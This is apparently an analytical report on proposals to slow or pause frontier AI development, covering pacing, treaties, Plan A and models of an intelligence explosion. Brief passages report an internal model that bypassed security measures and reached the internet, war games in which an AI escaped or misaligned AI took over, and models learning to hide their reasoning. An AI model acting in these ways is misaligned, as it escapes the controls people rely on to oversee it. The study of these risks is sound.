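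A panel of leading experts would decide when the intelligence explosion was beginning. They would have guidelines based on technical tests of AI, investment in the industry and economic statistics, but would ultimately rely on their judgement. American companies would then stop frontier development for a month while the government held a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on issues including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy and the rights of digital minds.

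MacAskill thinks politicians find it hard to respond to a change that speeds up gradually, and that a declared starting point would give them a reason to act. By then the signs would be clearer, and AI could help people work out what to do. But the panel would have to act while weaker countries could still bargain, before one country had become much more powerful than all the others. A month is short enough that the leading country would probably keep its lead.

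A month is very little time to negotiate treaties on so many subjects. MacAskill expects that governments would do much of the work beforehand if they knew a convention was coming, much as work on a new country's constitution often begins well before its convention meets. He also accepts that the plan suits an explosion lasting months or a few years. If AI improved drastically within weeks, the delegates would arrive too late unless the pause started automatically. He describes the plan as a high-level sketch and does not currently intend to develop it further.

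The proposal's most useful feature is that it lets a panel of experts decide when to pause. Chan and colleagues list indicators without saying when a government should act on them, whereas a panel could reach a decision even if the indicators conflicted. But the experts might be as divided as the ones CSET consulted, and many of the people best qualified to serve work for the companies that would have to pause. The panel should probably act on fairly weak evidence, because a false alarm would delay development by a month, while missing a real warning could mean losing the whole opportunity. If it acted too early, though, the convention might end before politicians believed anything unusual was happening. MacAskill suggests that the convention could extend the pause, but the United States would have committed only to the first month.

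### Who would benefit

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) covered the reaction to Amodei's November plan. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often at the expense of smaller competitors.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this proposal. It sells access to frontier models, and it was among the leaders when Amodei proposed slowing everyone down. It already has evaluators in its offices, so a law requiring them would add less to its costs than to its rivals'. A reputation for safety also helps it recruit. Amodei writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Anthropic's shares had started trading only that month, and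 *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they rose by about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. One morning's trading is little evidence of why investors were buying, but they clearly did not see the delay as a disaster.

However, some parts of the plan would be odd requests from a company that only wanted protection. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The plan would also let a government agency stop Anthropic's own training runs, and would exempt small companies until they came near the frontier. Sceptics can reply that an essay does not commit Anthropic to anything, and that a draft Anthropic bill leaked in October gave the government a narrower power to block models. The best test of Anthropic's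 motives will be which provisions its lobbyists defend once Congress starts to remove them.

Sacks also makes the simpler objection that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). This is true of any single company, as Anthropic's delay shows. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and may not reduce the danger much if they carry on. Amodei says that some agreements between companies are legally difficult without government support. Competition law, for instance, generally discourages rivals from agreeing to delay their products. Sacks's point explains why Anthropic should do more by itself, but it doesn't solve the problem of coordination.

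Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's worries are sincere but objects to letting him set the pace, noting that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators invited by a company lack that power. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that evaluators who work beside those employees, doing similar work for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply to join them. If the company paid evaluators the full rate, they would depend on it even more. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

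Karpf wrote in September, when the evaluators were Anthropic's only firm commitment. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei himself warned in November against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. His proposed law would give the decisions to public officials, which answers much of Karpf's objection if Congress passes it in that form. While Amodei was calling for a slowdown, METR published its finding that Anthropic was speeding up, which suggests that invited evaluators can be useful. But METR has access only because Anthropic allows it. A law could fix this by having the government choose the evaluators and fund them through a fee that companies must pay whatever the evaluators conclude.

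OpenAI's plan leaves more of this problem unsolved. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security measures and reached the internet without permission. But Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman gave the government no role and named no means of enforcement. Karpf's objection applies in full to their plan, because it leaves companies to set the limits and judge whether they have kept to them.

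### Lost benefits

Slowing AI could also delay cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows from experience the harm a delay can do.

A waiting period would harm patients less than a pause on releases would, because hospitals and drug companies could use a new model from its first day on sale. The rule would only keep the model out of research on more capable models. Patients would still lose any benefits that later models would have brought sooner, though some of that loss might be small because clinical trials would take years anyway. The fifth principle could do more harm, since it might keep a useful medical model off the market until the company had built safeguards against, say, its use in designing pathogens. Whether the delay is worth it depends heavily on how likely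 a catastrophe is and how much researchers would learn in the extra time.

### Too little slowing

Other critics think pacing would slow AI development far too little. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50, but he changed this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He wants Anthropic to stop, even if its competitors keep going, and to tell the public why. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

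Pacing makes most sense if researchers can expect to solve the main safety problems in the year or two it might provide. If those problems would take twenty years, 90-day waits would only postpone disaster. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not believe that now. Häggström thinks the company should stop without waiting for its rivals. Because those rivals might continue, many people who share his fears want governments to stop everyone at once by treaty.

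## The case for delaying superintelligence by treaty

Supporters of a treaty think that a country in an AI race can regulate itself only lightly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains why in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An American government could make its companies slow down, but only until China was about to overtake them, so all its safeguards together could delay them by no more than a few months. If making advanced AI safe takes years, that won't be enough.

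Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else had to, some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want an agreement that covers every country and lets each side verify compliance for itself. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and a treaty that actually bound China would remove that reason.

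### A draft treaty to stop

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty. It starts from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would cause human extinction. A government could be much less certain of this and still have reason to sign. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely than that.

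The United States and China would lead the coalition and run its executive council. The treaty's main rule would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a chip performs. Training below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor it. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. That limit is about a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading open Chinese model in early 2025. People could keep using existing models.

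To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored building. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few factories make them. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, though it would be easier, because a hidden stock could be dangerous even if it became a tiny share of the world's total, and each side would assume the other had one.

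The draft would also ban some research. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in a week or two, and nobody would be monitoring it. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved as much computation as about two years of typical progress. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting science, but they think a limit on computing power would soon be useless without the ban. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews and intelligence work. Specialised AI, such as the software in self-driving cars, would stay legal.

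Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and eventually more direct efforts to disrupt their projects. The halt could last decades. One possible condition for ending it is that alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They wrote that their rules would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but that advances in AI could make them less effective. At the usual rate of algorithmic progress, each year of delay would let developers stay within the same limit while training a model that would have needed three times as much computation a year earlier. A bigger problem is that Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could do much AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people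 use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI already does a growing share of the research at companies such as Anthropic, so a treaty signed now would probably need the more intrusive checks that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, tells a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It goes year by year like *AI 2027*, but the group offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

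In the story, the deal begins in 2029 with crude checks. Kokotajlo says two governments could start today, with no new technology, by sending people into each other's data centres to check that the chips are cold and switched off. This would be expensive, because it would also cut off every customer. A better stopgap would be a device that lets a data centre serve customers but prevents large training runs. In the story, AI development stops for about six months while engineers install this equipment. Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost several billion dollars, a small amount compared with what companies spend on data centres.

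A more permanent system follows, in which companies train their models in data centres whose activity anyone in the world can inspect, while the data centres that serve customers stay private. Each government regulates its own country's companies but can see what the other permits, and the two jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. They then put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, under heavy guard, and raise the ceiling again only when they are satisfied with the results.

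Either government might cheat. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, says the planners expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that China hides the rest and uses them for the most dangerous project it can, and they calculate that this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. To people who think a small secret project could do it in two years, Kokotajlo replies that if so few chips were enough, today's companies, which have vastly more, could do it within months, and the present race would be even more dangerous than he thinks. His reply is fair, but it also means that the faster AI can improve, the harder the treaty would be to enforce.

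The last part of the plan, "mutually assured compute destruction", deals with what happens if the agreement fails. Each side would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since signing. New American chips might stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and new Chinese chips might need a code from the United States. Or the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without bombing its homeland.

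Those proposing the plan give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo thinks that even if governments adopted it, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### A slowdown that would not feel slow

Life would change bewilderingly fast under Plan A. AI that matches the best experts but costs less is in effect a second population of workers, which grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots, perhaps doubling once or twice a year. In the scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments eventually agree to cap growth at one doubling a year because faster growth seems too destabilising. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, by comparison, world output doubles over four years.

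By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a collapse in most prices. The exact figures deserve little trust, but they show what "slow" means in this scenario. Kokotajlo expects people to enjoy the wealth but find the social changes frightening, as old ideologies and political parties fall apart within a few years.

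Even if Plan A worked perfectly, it would therefore put ordinary policy under enormous strain. Legislatures would have to rebuild taxation, welfare and much else in less time than the European Union has taken to carry out a fraction of the Draghi report. Plan A expresses hope that AI advisers and forecasters would help voters and officials keep up.

### Making all the research public

Kokotajlo pressed for total research transparency, while some of his co-authors thought more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Under his version, roughly speaking, anyone could see what an AI company's researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. Model weights would stay secret, so criminals could not download a model and remove its safeguards.

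Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, supports the idea from experience. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes how METR spent months investigating whether AI companies might lose control of their systems. Its staff had to justify in advance why each piece of information they wanted to publish was relevant to misalignment. They could ask about dangers they had already thought of, such as whether a model reasons in a form that people cannot read, but they could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have uncovered a danger nobody had considered. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

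The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When the group could talk to other experts, those experts raised many points it had missed. In one exercise, a single METR employee worked inside a company for three weeks and could not tell even his own manager how it was going.

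Cotra thinks full transparency would help governments write better rules and make those rules much easier to enforce. The rules would be better because thousands of scientists could study how companies train their models and debate which practices are dangerous. As an example of easier enforcement, many companies say they try not to put too much pressure on a model's written reasoning during training, since this might teach the model to hide what it is thinking. Nobody has defined "too much", and several companies have reported training on this reasoning by accident. An outside auditor would need a precise definition and would have to ask the right questions. If everything were public, a rival's researchers could notice the problem and report it the same day, even if the rule was vague.

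This argument is convincing because rivals have the expertise and a motive to look for problems. They also have a motive to exaggerate, so a regulator would still need people who can tell a real danger from a commercial complaint. Cotra acknowledges huge drawbacks too: governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up nearly all their trade secrets, and America would lose much of its lead over China. She expects to end up with something more limited, based on outside auditors, and is especially keen on evaluators who work inside companies. But she warns that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust these systems.

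### Ordinary policy before a treaty

Both groups think governments should start acting before there is a treaty. Scher and colleagues propose building up to their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries. These measures would be useful mainly because they make the later stages possible.

Plan A would expand ordinary AI policy. For 2027, it recommends several measures that Narayanan and Kapoor also support, such as whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. It also calls for governments to fund verification devices and find out where the world's AI chips are. Kokotajlo would either enforce export controls properly or repeal them, because smuggling could ruin a future deal. If China's government doesn't know where the chips in China are, it can't prove to the United States that it isn't hiding them.

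In the story, America negotiates first and regulates afterwards. After criticism from Richard Ngo and others, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now wishes the story had America regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He tentatively suggests that Congress could limit research and training to 20% of a frontier company's computing power, compared with perhaps half today. This might slow AI progress by 25 to 50%. He argues that China would gain less than one might expect, because much of its progress comes from copying American ideas.

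If he is right, domestic rules could slow both countries somewhat and make an American offer to China more believable, which is more than treaty advocates usually acknowledge. But the rules would not provide the decade he thinks alignment may require, and their effect would weaken as Chinese companies made more discoveries of their own.

### Whether the two countries would sign

China's government may not want a deal. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, estimates America's lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. A confident rising power might not think it has to accept foreign inspectors to avoid defeat. A member of the Plan A team replied that if China caught up, America would have more reason to want an agreement, since the country falling behind usually does. But both countries have to agree at the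 same time, so the one in front must be willing to give up its advantage.

Kokotajlo thinks the country leading in AI would have good reasons to sign a treaty. A superintelligence might turn on its owner, which a nuclear weapon is very unlikely to do. Whoever controlled it could also use it to take over their own country, so American citizens, soldiers and politicians have reason to fear an American victory. Rivals who expected to lose everything might go to war before that happened. Any one of these reasons would be enough if leaders believed it, but few seem to yet.

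What is politically possible can change quickly in a crisis. After years of hostility, the Soviet Union and the United States became allies once Germany invaded Soviet territory in 1941. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. In a fair number, America and China agreed to a drastic shutdown, but usually only after an AI had escaped, when it was too late to help. Games with invited players are weak evidence of how real presidents would act, but they illustrate why both groups want a detailed text ready in advance, since nobody will have time to write one during a crisis.

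The same critic points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In its scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, which American officials think is dangerous and Chinese officials do not. The two presidents shout and threaten until China gives way. Governments usually sign agreements to avoid this kind of contest, and here each side would have the power to wreck the other's economy. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, but the evidence that an AI project is dangerous might be a split vote among experts. The Plan A team replied that even this much structure would be better than what exists now, and invited critics to suggest something better. That may be true, but a government deciding whether to sign will want to know what would protect its data centres if it lost a dispute.

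### If the deal broke down

Arms control agreements often fail. Alexander notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. Under Plan A, governments would let companies build far more data centres during the slowdown. If the agreement collapsed, a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033 with that extra computing power.

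In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden towers to study the fire. Davidson adds that the world would have a public collection of powerful algorithms that governments had judged too dangerous to use. Anyone who left the agreement could start using them almost at once, and more companies and countries could do so as they acquired enough chips.

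The power to destroy new data centres should prevent this, but a government might not use it. By the mid-2030s, most of the economy would run on those data centres. If China broke the rules in a way that was probably harmless, an American president might not accept a depression to stop it. Kokotajlo concedes this but says that governments would act if they were frightened enough. His main worry is that they would wrongly approve something dangerous.

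Davidson would restrict new chips and let software improve, because a country that left the deal would then need years to build more data centres. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but prefers his own version, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Spare computing power would also let companies use safer designs that run less efficiently. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, someone replying to Davidson argues that a faster explosion would not necessarily be more dangerous if researchers had spent the years before it learning how to align AI. This depends on how much they learn. In about two of the group's war games, governments limited computing power without opening up the research, and alignment made little progress. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

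The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave less room for a sudden jump in AI capabilities if it ended, because it would hold back both progress in algorithms and large training runs. But it might have to last for decades, and existing chips would survive, so a country that left could still move quickly. Scher and colleagues considered having governments scrap the chips and the factories that make them, which might give other countries a decade to respond if one left, but chose the milder version so that people could keep using current AI.

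### Surveillance and state power

Both plans would give governments new ways to watch people. The critic of Plan A is most worried about ordinary use of AI, because officials would have physical access to the data centres that handle nearly everyone's requests. Plan A would guarantee that no records are kept on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide, while up to 100 billion would have no such guarantee. It would also ban advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid monitoring by running a good model at home. If people use AI to run their businesses and plan election campaigns, monitoring this use could be very useful to a government that wanted to stay in power. The two governments could also keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules, since the deal includes no penalty for doing so.

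The Plan A team replied that the deal would still work without the ban on open models and with much more private use. They also think a race would lead to worse surveillance, because one or two companies or governments would control the best AI and nobody outside could see what they had trained it to do. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

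This is a good reason to prefer either treaty to a race that ends in superintelligence. It is much less persuasive to someone who expects AI to develop slowly, because they would be accepting the surveillance to prevent something they don't expect to happen. The Plan A team's concessions suggest that much of the surveillance is optional, so negotiators could remove that part before asking anyone to sign.

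### The price of waiting

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful technology, possibly for decades, so it could delay cures for much longer than pacing would. But Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, people would spend the next twenty years finding uses for it, with effects as large as those of the internet. Alexander points out that delay also has dangers, because the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic adds up each year and a trustworthy AI might help prevent them. He thinks this supports a delay of decades at most.

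Alexander also argues that Plan A would hardly feel like a sacrifice, because its economy would grow far faster than most technology enthusiasts expect and might produce cancer cures by 2035. But this reply assumes that AI is close to transforming everything. He admits that if AI will only produce a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything", and in that case neither treaty would be justified.

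## How fast could capabilities grow?

Alexander's doubt about his own plan applies to the whole dispute. If AI research settles at one and a half times its old speed, governments that fall behind can catch up, and a treaty or even a 90-day wait would sacrifice a lot for little extra safety. If research keeps accelerating until a year's progress takes five weeks, a legislature that needs eighteen months to pass a law can hardly respond in time. The camps disagree about policy partly because they disagree about which of these will happen, and economists have recently tried to quantify this.

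### The feedback loop, step by step

Let *S* be the amount of AI work a company's software gets from a fixed stock of chips. If *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Software improves as research accumulates, but ideas usually get harder to find. We can represent both facts simply by assuming that *S* is proportional to the total research done so far, raised to a power *r*, which economists call the returns to research effort. Each time total research doubles, *S* doubles *r* times, so it becomes 2.8 times as large if *r* = 1.5 but only 1.7 times as large if *r* = 0.8.

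While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. After full automation, effort grows in proportion to *S*, because better software means more researchers. The rest is algebra, with *R* for the research accumulated so far:

1. New research arrives at a rate proportional to *S*, so *R* grows by a percentage proportional to *S*/*R*.
2. Since *S* is *R* to the power *r*, the percentage growth of *S* is *r* times that of *R*, and is therefore also proportional to *S*/*R*.
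3. *R* is *S* to the power 1/*r*. The growth rate of software is therefore proportional to *S* to the power (1 − 1/*r*).

If that last exponent is positive, every improvement makes the next come sooner. The table assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for today's software progress.

| *r* | Exponent (1 − 1/*r*) | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
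|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 19% longer | 21 months | 9.2 years |
| 1 | 0 | The same | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 21% shorter | 17 days | 1.6 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. Even at *r* = 0.8, where there is no explosion, this happens within a decade. But the pace of improvement falls by more than four fifths over those ten doublings, whereas at *r* = 1.5 it rises tenfold. The value of *r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually reach physical limits.

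### Estimates of *r*

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper uses a slightly more general formula that separates λ, which measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once, from β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this formula, *r* is λ/β, and the growth rate is proportional to software raised to the power (λ − β). This matches the formula above exactly when λ is 1, and in both versions progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

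Their numbers come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the three gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, and research reaches ten times its present pace after about 17 months, if nothing else slows it.

A λ of 1.40 is unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In most models of this kind, λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping *r* the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which makes little difference to a government. *r* matters more. With λ at 1, reaching the tenfold pace takes about three years if *r* is 1.2 and a little over one year if *r* is 1.9.

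The estimates are also very uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval includes values of *r* below 1, at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each field, a crude measure. Their data also come from years when companies were adding computing power very quickly. Some of the progress they credited to research may have needed that extra computing power, which would make their estimates of *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low.

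Another problem with treating software as a single quantity is that it implies enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, by this logic, some number of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research a company gets per chip on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the work it can already do, but progress still has to wait for people to do the rest. Without efficiency gains, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks as capability improves.

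Recent data give returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both are above 1, so the central estimates imply an explosion, but efficiency is only barely above 1 and its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli randomly sampled each input from its uncertainty distribution, 49% of draws led to an explosion. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress did, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for training or experiments, so the 49% should not be read as a forecast.

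Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Each extra point on the index requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. If algorithms improve in proportion to research, the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

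Starting in February 2025, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points, and over the same period the company's staff came to report being four times as productive with AI. One rough estimate from these figures is that productivity grew about 9% per point. For the loop to become self-sustaining, productivity would have had to grow more than ninefold over those 16 points. The loop could still reach that threshold, because the return per point has been rising.

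The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of ten times a year, which covers more than the main stage of training. With that estimate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold productivity figure is very likely too high. On this evidence, nobody can say with confidence whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

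### What could hold the loop back

The loop might stall even if *r* is well above 1, because researchers need more than ideas. The most important potential bottleneck is computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between chips and staff from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If chips and researchers can replace each other, the companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee.

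For every 1% by which chips became cheaper relative to wages, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6%, which suggests that researchers can make up for scarce chips. But frontier models were also growing, so a full-size experiment took more and more computation. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the 2.6% figure fell to roughly zero. If the adjusted estimate is right, each researcher needs a certain number of large experiments, and a million extra researchers without extra chips would achieve almost nothing.

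These opposite answers come from the same 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of experiments, but the gap is so large that the study is weak evidence for either answer.

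How fast capabilities grow depends heavily on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work at full size. They already do this to some extent, and better methods would make the supply of chips less of a constraint. If they can't, progress would continue at a pace set largely by how quickly companies acquire chips. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so that pace would not be slow by ordinary standards.

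Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will no longer supply enough new text to sustain even the current rate of progress. Companies have got round this in mathematics and programming by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. The method suits AI research too, because an AI agent can change some code, run it and measure whether it is faster. It is less promising in biology, where checking an answer may take months in a laboratory.

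Some research tasks may stay hard to automate, and a few of these can slow down the whole research process. By Tadepalli's formula, if AI could do half of all research tasks, with unlimited computing power for them, total research capacity would rise only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the maximum would be about 370 times the original capacity, and at 99% it would be more than 100,000 times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. This makes the AI Futures Project's expectation of a sudden jump near full automation more believable, and makes a modest speed-up today weak evidence against a large one later.

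Training time could also limit growth. A large training run can take three months or more, but in the table above, the tenth doubling at *r* = 1.5 takes 17 days. To keep up that pace, companies would have to shorten their runs drastically, improve capabilities much more with each run, or get most of their improvement without a new run, for instance by repeatedly refining an existing model. Nobody knows how far companies could take any of these approaches.

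If a trip round the loop always takes some minimum time, the infinite progress that the equations above can predict is impossible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers the following sequence plausible instead:

- Progress starts at the steady pace that human researchers can sustain.
- As AI takes over, each trip round the loop gets shorter and growth accelerates.
- The loop reaches its minimum length, and growth settles at a much faster but steady rate.
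- Software approaches some limit and progress levels off.

Even a one-time speedup would give governments reason to worry. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### How much of the research AI does now

The simplest measure of automation is still Anthropic's figure for the share of research done with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% in five months. If that meant AI could do 26% of research tasks, Tadepalli's formula would cap the resulting speed-up at a little over twofold, close to the near-doubling of progress that METR found at Anthropic. The agreement is partly coincidence, because Anthropic's figure measures a share of work rather than a share of tasks, and AI also helps with work that people supervise closely. Still, both figures suggest a large speed-up, well short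 of an explosion.

Staff estimates are harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions both the fourfold estimate and how productivity turns into progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity uplift it had observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's writer guesses that about fivefold would be enough, if that means researchers work five times as fast. If the smaller number is right, a company could be much closer to a dramatic acceleration than its own estimates imply.

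*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested AI's research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running, on eight open-ended AI research problems. For years, the standard reply to figures like those above had been that AI could write code but lacked this judgement. In the test, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate coding agent, the same throughout, carried them out. Compared with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. This efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

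That result matters for the chip shortage because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs to run fewer of them. It does not show that AI can choose which problems to work on. In a different test, Anthropic's TASTE, models are given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and must identify which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Other human researchers agree with those preferences about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, and guessing would score 50%. Judging a proposal is more subjective than improving a measurable score, so AI may be better than experts at running a project but still worse at deciding which project to start.

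Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. But the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI could handle projects that take an expert several months.

Overall capabilities have also begun to improve faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Companies turned to reasoning models around then, so the speedup may have nothing to do with automated research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Anthropic's analysis of a further jump in early 2026. Growth became 1.9 times as fast if the new trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.3 times as fast if it starts one model later. Because the estimate depends so much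 on a single model, the new trend is too short to extrapolate.

### How the forecasts of November 2025 have done

In their joint essay *Common Ground*, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat expert humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. A year later, that prediction looks sound, and perhaps too cautious. Anthropic reports that AI's score on one test of reproducing research results rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could do tasks that take people at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR could measure.

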